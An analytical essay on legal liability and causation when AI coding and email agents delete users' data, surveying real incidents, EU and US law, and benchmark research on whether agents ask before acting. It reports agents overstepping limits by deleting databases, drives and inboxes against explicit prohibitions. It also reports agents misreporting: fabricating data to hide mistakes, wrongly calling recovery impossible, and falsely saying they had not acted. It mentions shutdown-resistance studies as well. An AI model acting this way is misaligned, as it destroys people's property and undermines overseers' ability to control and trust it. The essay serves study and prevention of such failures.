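The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it. The state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about what an AI system had done. The final text addresses much of that concern by still allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

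If the client with the tax penalty sues the accounting firm in California, the firm cannot simply answer that the AI agent acted on its own. It can still blame the bookkeeping-software company for supplying an agent that deleted folders without checking. If the firm sues that company, the company can still blame the firm's manager for writing an unclear message. The statute therefore leaves the argument about ambiguity largely unchanged, except that the parties must argue about each other's conduct rather than the agent's autonomy.

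The developer could also argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that a developer should not escape a negligence claim just because the chain of events was novel or obscure. The same reasoning applies to lost files. Anyone could predict that an AI agent with permission to delete folders would sometimes delete the wrong ones, even if nobody predicted that the model would take "old" to mean created before 2020.

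### Deleted data in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new rules for defective products that expressly cover deleted files, though mostly not those of businesses. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. An AI system launched in November 2026 can still come under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning later changes it substantially.

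The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes proving this excessively difficult, it may be enough to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer can't make it safe just by adding a warning.

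Article 7 of the European Union's directive lists circumstances that a court should consider, including reasonably foreseeable use, which covers predictable misuse such as mistakes caused by a lapse of concentration. The list does not mention unclear instructions from the user, but people write imprecise messages all the time, so a developer could hardly claim that one was unforeseeable. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

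Misreading an ambiguous message may not be a defect if the AI agent's reading was reasonable. Nobody is entitled to expect software that always guesses correctly, and an AI agent that asked about every file would be useless. An injured user would do better to argue that the AI agent was unsafe because it deleted things permanently when it could have moved them to a recoverable folder.

Compensation for lost data includes the cost of restoring it, but an owner with a free backup normally has no loss to claim. Only human beings can claim, and only for data that they do not use professionally. This exclusion is stricter for data than for physical property. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and personal purposes can claim for damage to the laptop, but not for the loss of a file used for both.

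Suppose a freelance photographer asks an AI agent to "delete the old shoots". It deletes her family pictures, a customer's wedding pictures, and portraits of her daughter that she also shows to potential customers. Each set costs €200 to recover. If the AI agent was defective, she can claim €200 for the family pictures and nothing for the other two sets. A court can reduce that sum if she was negligent, perhaps by switching off the backup the developer provided, but not because a third party, such as the storage company, also contributed to the loss.

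The accounting firm gets nothing under the European Union's directive, because it is not a human being and its folders are professional data. Its client is a human being, but the firm was using her tax records professionally, so her claim would probably fail too. Her tax penalty is a purely financial loss, and the directive does not cover such losses on their own. Both would have to rely on national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

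### What the contract leaves with the user

A business that loses files therefore depends heavily on its contract with the supplier. Desai and Riedl expect companies that offer AI agents to use much the same terms of service as other software companies, which don't promise that the product will work perfectly. Software terms also commonly limit how much the supplier has to pay.

Suppose the accounting firm pays $100 a month for the AI agent, and the contract limits the bookkeeping-software company's liability to twelve months' fees. Even if the firm proves that the agent was defective, it recovers at most $1,200 of its $50,000 loss and bears the rest. The bookkeeping-software company may have little choice about the limit. If its contract with the developer contains a similar one, the company would have to pay the rest of any larger claim itself.

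Such a limit has some justification. The firm knows what its folders are worth and whether it has copies, and a supplier that had to insure every customer's files would charge everyone more. But the firm can't retrain the model, and a supplier that risks only $1,200 has little financial reason, apart from its reputation, to prevent a $50,000 loss. Desai and Riedl also point out that software providers have more power than users. A small accounting firm will probably have to accept the standard terms or do without the AI agent.

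The limit does not bind outsiders such as the client, who never agreed to it. She can still sue the developer or the bookkeeping-software company if she has a negligence claim against them. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability, so the photographer would keep her €200 whatever terms she had accepted.

The contract may itself be ambiguous. It might, for example, make the customer responsible for "all actions taken on the customer's instructions". The bookkeeping-software company would argue that the AI agent deleted the forty folders because the manager told it to clear out old ones. The firm would argue that she never instructed it to delete the folders of active clients. Both readings are sensible, and a court might well adopt the firm's because the company wrote the clause.

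## What recorded AI deletions show about the instructions given

Users have reported many real cases in which an AI agent deleted something valuable. These reports can sound like stories about misunderstood instructions, but an AI agent can delete the wrong thing for several reasons. At the accounting firm, they might look like this:

- **Ambiguous instruction.** The manager writes "old client folders", and the AI agent follows the reading she did not have in mind.
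- **Clear prohibition broken.** She writes "delete nothing", and it deletes the folders anyway.
- **Prohibition forgotten.** She writes "delete nothing" on Monday, but by Wednesday the software has dropped her message from the text it works from.
- **Mistaken belief about the facts.** She tells it to delete the folders of departed clients, and it runs the right command on the wrong server. "Belief" here only means that the software acts as if something false were true.

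The manager is partly responsible for an ambiguous message, but she could hardly have improved on "delete nothing".

### The PocketOS database

One of the best-known cases happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The AI agent was doing a "routine task" in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes. When some login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

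To send commands to Railway, which hosted the database, the AI agent needed a token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and says he did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the live customer database within nine seconds. This also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the people who came to collect cars.

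The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Neither Crane's account nor Railway's suggests that the instruction had two meanings, as that phrase might imply, though Crane does not quote the instruction. Nobody had asked the AI agent to delete anything. Similarly, in agency law, a driver's implied authority to buy gasoline for a trip does not include authority to sell the car.

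It is also not clear that the agent broke a prohibition. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the AI agent ignored instructions against destructive commands. But the rule it quoted afterwards was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the command to Railway did not involve it. A sensible employee would infer from the rule that the company did not want anything important destroyed without permission, but the wording does not cover what happened. The agent also quoted what seems to have been a rule against guessing. That rule is more relevant, but software can follow it only if it can tell when it is guessing.

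The AI agent most likely acted on a mistaken belief. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It could have checked which environments used the volume, read Railway's documentation, or asked Crane. Even if its guess had been right, it would have deleted a volume that nobody had told it to delete.

In Railway's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the AI agent to delete a database. He disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token gives full access, because customers can create narrower ones, but admits that Railway did not make it obvious which kind to choose. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had been granted a token with full permissions, although Crane and Abdelwahab both wrote that the AI agent had found the token. Crane at first restored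 a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays API deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did.

### Prohibitions that the AI agent broke

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, a software development platform, deleted a database of executives' contact details while working for Jason Lemkin, a technology investor. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes an article saying that Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days and had built the whole app on Replit, including its database. The agent could therefore change the live data as well as the code.

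Replit's AI agent emptying Lemkin's database during a code freeze is best described as a broken prohibition. Even if a code freeze might be said to apply only to code, an order to stop changing a program can't reasonably be read as permission to empty its database. The agent also produced fake data that hid its mistakes, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), which mentions the case. Lemkin got his data back.

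Crane describes an even clearer example from December 2025. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the AI agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A human employee who did this would probably meet the Canadian test for insubordination. With software, the cause can also be a bug. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical one in the feature that was supposed to keep the agent from acting before the user approved its plan.

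### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her own computer, to help with her email. When she connected another inbox, she told it, "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). It started deleting emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

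Goldman (2026) reports that the AI agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails. Goldman also reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox, and that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Yue's explanation was compaction. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once. When a task outgrows that limit, the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that her instruction was lost in the process. If she is right, the prohibition was clear, but the model no longer had it.

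Yue was not certain this was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected standing instructions to be proactive were a cause. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. If one of those instructions survived compaction and her prohibition did not, the AI agent would have had only the encouragement to act.

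Compaction also does not fully explain why the agent kept going. Over three minutes Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", and her screenshot shows the agent running more commands. These were new messages, so the software had no obvious reason to summarise them away. The software may have held them until a batch of commands finished, or the model may have received them and carried on, but the screenshot does not show which happened.

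The AI agent also had more access than it needed, because it only needed permission to read emails to suggest which ones to delete. If Yue had been able to limit it to that, the agent would have done little harm when it lost her instruction.

### The right task on the wrong files

On 27 November 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped the D drive of a photographer in Greece, whom The Register calls Tassos M. He was building a program to sort photographs by rating. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* explains that he needed to restart a server, which meant deleting its cache of temporary files. He asked Antigravity to do it.

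The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D drive without asking for confirmation. Tassos might have noticed that the command targeted the whole drive if Antigravity had shown it to him first, but he was using Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without approval.

The request could only sensibly have meant the server's cache, not the whole drive. Tassos accepted some responsibility for trusting the tool, but thought its maker shared the blame for not guarding against an obviously dangerous command. He had backed up most of the files on another drive. Google said it was investigating.

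A developer who used Anthropic's Claude Code in September 2026 gave much more careful instructions. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told it to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of his eleven repair jobs went well. For the last, Claude Code had to rebuild a test folder called the mirror, which contained 614 links that looked like ordinary Windows folders but pointed to his working files.

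*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletions to a clean-up script that the AI agent had written itself. The script did not recognise the links, so it followed them and deleted what it found. It removed about 55,550 files when it should have removed only about 7,300. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the other 48,218 disappeared in 103 seconds. The developer had no realistic chance of interrupting the script. It also destroyed the earlier versions saved in Git, which he would have needed to restore the files.

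Other cases from 2026 also seem to involve mistaken beliefs. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the same model mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives a more technical cause, a variable collision, in which a program uses one name for two different things.

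In March, Claude Code deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a website with a course platform, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within a day. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, admitted that he had relied too much on the AI agent. He added backups, daily tests of whether he could restore them, and settings that block deletion. Chandler notes that none of these precautions changed the agent itself. They would help whether an agent had misread an instruction or chosen the wrong target.

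### Was any instruction really ambiguous?

The best candidate for an ambiguous instruction is a request to "clean up". In December 2025, a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages (ready-made software that a program uses) in an old repository, a folder of code. The user could have meant removing the unused packages, deleting all of them to reinstall later, or just tidying the files that list them. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a repost of the user's account, does not give the exact prompt.

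Willison (2025) quotes the command that Claude Code ran: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are folders that might belong to an old repository, and it is debatable whether the user wanted them deleted. The last item, `~/`, is the user's entire home folder, including the desktop and documents. No reasonable reading of "clean up my packages" includes deleting that folder, so the instruction's ambiguity did not cause the serious loss.

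The September incident comes close to a latent ambiguity, like the one in the case of the two ships named *Peerless*. An instruction to clear out the mirror sounds clear until one learns that some of its folders are links. It could then mean deleting the links or the files they lead to. But the developer had ruled out the second reading by telling the AI agent to leave the originals alone.

Some instructions, such as "fix this", have one meaning but are very broad and leave the method open. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from an accountants' professional body, retells a Financial Times report about Amazon's AI coding assistant, Kiro. In December 2025, an engineer reportedly let Kiro resolve a problem on its own, and it disrupted a system for tracking cloud costs for 13 hours. Amazon blamed wrongly set permissions and said that any tool or manual action could have caused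 the same problem.

We have too little information about two recent cases to say what went wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes one in which William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox. Ambiguity is unlikely to be the cause, because renumbering pages does not ordinarily include deleting them, but Claude could have broken a rule or mistaken one file for another.

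Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an AI agent that reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish competition show from a production server. A backup system had also failed, so the makers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. Nobody has reported what the agent was supposed to be doing. TV4, which had commissioned the show, attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI.

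None of the well-known cases therefore closely resembles the accounting firm's. The agents in the PocketOS and Antigravity cases probably acted on mistaken beliefs. The Replit agent broke a prohibition, and the agent that handled Yue's inbox probably forgot one. A clearer instruction from the user would probably have made little difference in any of these cases.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

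When Crane asked the AI agent to explain the PocketOS deletion, it replied that it had "violated every principle I was given". He treated this as an admission, "on the record, in writing". But the explanation was new text that the model generated after the event. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems produce such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that they can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear.

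The model can reread the earlier commands and messages if they are still in the conversation, as an outside engineer could. Rereading can make its explanation useful, but it does not give the model a reliable memory of what caused the deletion. Another model given the same transcript might well confess just as apologetically to a deletion it had not made.

The user's question also affects the agent's answer. Tassos asked whether he had ever given permission to delete everything on the drive. "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that," Antigravity replied, and said it was "deeply, deeply sorry". The reply was true but did not explain how the command came to target the whole drive. An employee who has made a serious mistake has a reason to claim that the instruction was unclear, whereas an AI agent facing an angry user may accept too much blame. The PocketOS agent treated a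 rule about git commands as if it covered the deletion, and Crane did not question this.

An AI agent can also be wrong about matters that are easy to check. Replit's agent said it could not restore Lemkin's database, but a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

The confession matters for classifying PocketOS because it is the main evidence that the AI agent believed only staging used the volume. That is a plausible guess, but it needs support from a log, a record that the software makes as it works. A useful log would contain the exact instruction, the rules the model was given, what it had looked up about the volume, and any reasoning it wrote before sending the command. If the agent had looked up the volume and found a label for the live database, it would be much harder to believe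 that the agent thought only staging used it.

In Yue's case, the most important evidence is the summary that the software wrote during compaction. If the summary left out her instruction, her explanation is probably right. If it included the instruction, the AI agent violated a prohibition that was still in its context. The log should also show when her stop messages reached the model.

The explanation of the December Mac deletion is more credible because it came from a log. Claude pointed to the command, and anyone can see that it ends in `~/`. But the command doesn't show why the AI agent included those characters. Reasoning the model wrote beforehand would be better evidence than an apology, though it might omit something that influenced the result. Investigators could also restore the original conditions and run the task many times with one sentence of the instruction changed. If the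 deletions stopped, that would be good evidence that the sentence mattered.

Logs do not always survive. *Incident report*, posted on Google's developer forum, describes a search for the records of an Antigravity session that crashed in June 2026. The search turned up corrupted or empty logs. An AI agent that can delete a home folder can also delete any logs stored there, so logs are safest somewhere the agent can't write to.

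### How far the record can be trusted

Most of these accounts come from the person who lost the data or from a company that might be blamed for it. Crane had contacted lawyers when he published his post, and Railway was defending its service to other customers. Both may be honest, but each had reasons to emphasise the other's mistakes. The September developer's Reddit post is no longer online, so readers cannot check it. Users also sometimes blame the wrong program. One developer reported that Claude Code kept wiping uncommitted changes to a project, then found that a tool they had built was wiping them.

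Dramatic cases also get more attention. A company that loses its database in nine seconds is more likely to make the news, especially if the AI agent swears in its apology, than a user who restores three folders from the recycle bin after an agent misread "old" and deleted them. People whose own wording caused the trouble may also be less willing to publish it. The public record therefore probably understates how often ambiguous instructions cause losses.

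Larger collections of incidents do not solve this problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells security software and has an interest in the subject. Chandler cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation, of 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions between October 2025 and March 2026. That count does not show how many were deletions.

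Neither figure is a failure rate, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well. If the 188 failures came from 100,000 risky tasks, the rate would be about one in 530, but if they came from 10 million, it would be about one in 53,000. In the reports, successful tasks mostly appear as background to a disaster, like Yue's weeks with the test inbox or the ten repair jobs before the one that went wrong. To measure how often AI agents misread ambiguous instructions, researchers need to write the instructions themselves and record every result.

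## Whether AI agents notice ambiguity and ask

Several research groups have given AI agents deliberately incomplete or ambiguous instructions. Because the researchers know what they left out, they can tell whether the agent needed to ask.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models repair software when the problem report lacks detail. It used 500 reports from public Python projects, all of which human reviewers had judged clear enough to act on. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each report as a short summary without most of the detail, such as error messages and sample code. Six models then tried to make the repairs from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with the chance to question a simulated user. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered only from the full report.

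The models almost never asked questions unless the researchers prompted them to. When the researchers required questions, all six models solved more problems than they did from the summary alone, with a gain of 74 per cent in the best case. With questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate with full reports, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent of its own full-report rate.

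Requiring a model to ask questions does not show whether it can tell when it needs to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore also gave models either a full report or a summary at random and made questions optional. When the prompt allowed questions, Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44 per cent of the summaries. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, Sonnet 4 failed to ask for 18 per cent of the summaries and asked needlessly for 3 per cent of the full reports. With the same prompt, Llama asked questions for 94 per cent of the summaries, but also for 93 per cent of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder, an open model from Alibaba, never asked questions for either.

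The better models also asked better questions. Sonnet 4 usually searched the code first and then asked about four questions per task, mostly about things it could not learn from the code. Qwen asked about six when it had to ask, including some it could have answered by looking. These models are now old, and a bad repair is easy to discard, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an AI agent behaves when a wrong guess destroys something.

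### Destructive tasks with an unclear target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more dangerous work. Its 69 tasks came from routine software operations, and many involved deleting something, such as old builds or expired files. Each task had 32 versions of its instruction, all with the same files, tools and correct action. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and identified the target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to systems that other people used. The vaguest versions identified the target only by a phrase such as "the old one", which fitted several items.

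Five combinations of model and coding tool ran the instructions without human approval. DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode asked a question in 1.7 per cent of its runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5 per cent. The tool also made a large difference, as OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own tool but 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's tool makes it easier for the model to ask the user a question.

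When the AI agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or more than the task required in between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. When they acted on an exactly named target, they did the right thing and nothing else in 67.9 per cent of runs, but with the vaguest target they did so in only 8.6 per cent. Part of that fall is due to the design, since nobody can reliably pick the right item when several fit the description. It is more troubling that the agents still acted in 59.5 per cent of all runs with the vaguest target, compared with 70.9 per cent when the target was exact.

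The possible damage barely affected whether the models acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0 per cent when it would spread. The second figure should have been far lower, because the decision to ask should depend as much on the size of the loss as on the chance of error. However, the models were small, and they could judge the stakes only from the wording. The scoring also accepts only one correct action per task, so it may have penalised some defensible choices, as the airline benchmark that Cao examined did.

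Stronger models had similar trouble on *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to complete, and the other contains a single problem that should stop the AI agent, such as an ambiguous request or contradictory conditions. To pass, an AI agent has to complete the first task and either refuse the second or ask about it. The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs. Where the problem was an ambiguous action, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the best result, 53.3 per cent.

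Liu and colleagues also found that the models were no more careful when they could change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5 per cent of the problem tasks that called for a change and 61.8 per cent of those that called only for information. These figures count refusals as well as questions, so they don't show how often the models asked.

A question can also come too late. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the conditions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. In 2.6 per cent of the problem tasks, the AI agent went ahead and then told the user that it had not. A user who believed this might not look for the damage until it was too late to repair.

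### Judging an action and carrying it out

Models can respond strongly to irreversibility when they are shown an action and asked to judge it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, each with one proposed action, and let them choose to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user wants to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the proposed action moves a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days. In a matching scenario, the request is the same but the action deletes the image permanently. Across twelve such pairs, the models chose to act between 16.7 and 63.3 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible.

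Ji and colleagues' AI agents had to find the right action themselves, while Pochampally's models were shown it, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and stopped showing the proposed action, every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 per cent of its verdicts to 4.2 per cent of the tasks. Several things changed between the two versions, including the answer format, so the cause is unclear. But the drop does make a model's verdict on a hypothetical deletion poor evidence of what it will do with a real one.

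The three computer-science students who independently labelled the scenarios also disagreed often, and were unanimous on only 79 of the 156. In one set of scenarios, the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, such as a list of calendar conflicts when the action was to move a meeting. Just over half of the students' votes still favoured acting, whereas most models almost never chose to. Anyone applying the substitution test to an AI agent would therefore have to decide whose judgement counts as competent, and three students are too few to settle that.

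Clear rules made it much easier for the models to decide whether to ask. When Pochampally gave three of them a written policy that determined whether to act or ask, they were right in at least 97.3 per cent of cases, averaged over the two kinds of answer. The few errors were unnecessary questions. An accounting firm could write a rule such as "Ask before permanently deleting any client folder," which would apply even if the AI agent never noticed that "old" had two meanings. But the test cases were short and artificial, and some of the AI agents in the recorded incidents broke rules that were just as clear.

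### Restating the instruction

An experimenter can test whether ambiguity caused a deletion by rerunning the task with an instruction that has only one reading and changing nothing else. If the deletions continue, ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to harmless requests that an AI agent might take too far. In one, the user wants to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project notes and a file called `.env.old`. The file's name makes it look disposable, but it holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of the four coding tools they tested deleted the file.

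Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 76 such tasks, identical except that one stated what the AI agent was allowed to do. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the agent overstepped in 3 tasks when the prompt included that statement and in 12 when it did not. With GLM-4.6, it overstepped in none with the statement and in 13 without it. Most of the overreach in these tasks therefore depended on the statement being missing.

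The effect was much smaller in a broader set of 500 tasks, where Qu and colleagues also varied features such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files. For GLM-4.6, the difference was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 17.1 on the 76 tasks they had picked by hand. They treat the larger figure as an upper limit.

In the broader set, the coding tool mattered more than the statement. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of the tasks in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which is more likely to stop and ask whether to continue. This caution does not seem to have reduced task completion much. OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks than Claude Code, although the OpenHands results leave out runs that timed out.

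Researchers have used the same method in a dispute over why some models resist being shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was mistakenly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, rather than trying to preserve itself, as some had suspected. The resistance disappeared when the researchers stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models, also found that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was.

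Strength and clarity are easy to confuse in this kind of test. An instruction that takes priority over everything else is clearer than the original, but it is also more forceful. A model that obeys it may have understood the original but given it too little weight. An experimenter needs a third version that is forceful but still ambiguous to separate the two effects.

The accounting firm could run such a test on copies of its folders. It might give the AI agent each of three messages 100 times: the manager's original message, "It is extremely important that you clear out the old client folders", and "Clear out the folders of clients who have left". Suppose the AI agent deletes active clients' folders 60 times with the first message, 58 with the second and twice with the third. The firm could then blame the wording for nearly all of the deletions. If the second message had instead cut the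 number to five, a better explanation would be that the AI agent was careless until told the job was important.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

Developers test their own models for destructive actions and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI built a test for its GPT-6 Astra model after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI gives the model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In realistic browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions.

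Anthropic's results show a similar improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems, the live systems that a business depends on. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2 per cent and Mythos Preview 0.8 per cent. Anthropic also restarted models partway through recorded Claude Code sessions to see what they would do next, and Mythos Preview was again less destructive than Opus 4.6.

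Anthropic reported that destructive actions and excessive refusals both fell substantially from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, so the newer model does not seem to have scored well on such tests just by refusing more work.

These figures don't measure how often models misunderstand instructions. In OpenAI's test, a model oversteps when it goes outside an authorised target, so the test mainly measures whether the model respects a limit when it can't otherwise succeed. A model could score zero and still pick the wrong meaning of "old". The companies also designed their own tests, and the tasks were too different for a useful comparison between OpenAI's 0 per cent and Anthropic's 0.8 per cent.

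Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 also suggests that some of the remaining failures are not misunderstandings. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's researchers concluded from its internal workings that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. A model's awareness may not be much like a person's. But if the finding is right, these cases are more like the assistant who sees both meanings and deletes anyway than the one who never noticed the second, and a clearer instruction might not prevent them.

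### What the developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave, and both documents treat asking as a trade-off. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the trouble of a question. For a minor uncertainty, the model can often make a sensible assumption and state it. For longer tasks, the Model Spec says the model and the user should agree on a scope of autonomy, which covers what the model may do and when it should check back. Within that scope, the model should prefer reversible steps and be more willing to stop before a harmful side effect.

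Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, so the constitution says Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices visible and reversible. Claude should be especially cautious about destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

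OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both want an AI agent that received the accounting manager's message to move the folders somewhere recoverable, or to ask before destroying them. They differ more in method. OpenAI puts more weight on a scope agreed in advance, and Anthropic on the judgement of a conscientious professional. An agreed scope is easier to check afterwards, but it can also be ambiguous. Authorising the agent to "manage old client folders", for example, would leave it unclear whether the agent could destroy them.

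Both approaches resemble the legal duty to ask, which also depends on how obvious the doubt is and whether there is time to resolve it. But the experiments show that models can fall well short of what the companies want. The AI agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly reacted to the size of the possible damage, although both companies ask for more caution when an action could do serious harm.

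### Why more questions can make people less careful

AI agents that ask too rarely could be made to ask before every risky step, but people may then stop paying close attention to what they approve. Coding tools have for years used permission prompts, which show the user a command and wait for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention approval fatigue.

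Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from an earlier figure of 93 per cent that Ji and colleagues quote. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside company give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

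Suppose the accounting firm's AI agent is about to make the $50,000 mistake and shows the manager a prompt first. If she catches 17 per cent of such mistakes, the prompt saves $8,500 on average. If she catches only 5 per cent because she has already seen many other prompts that day, the same prompt saves $2,500.

The testers were working on a practice project and had nothing of their own to lose, so a manager looking at her own clients' folders would probably do better. But the command in the experiment was plainly dangerous, whereas a prompt to delete a list of folders created before 2020 would look routine to someone who expected old folders to be deleted.

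Interruptions also take time, and people try to avoid them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, notes that current AI agents have no robust way to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. The benchmark measures how much each question improves the result, but not how much it burdens the user.

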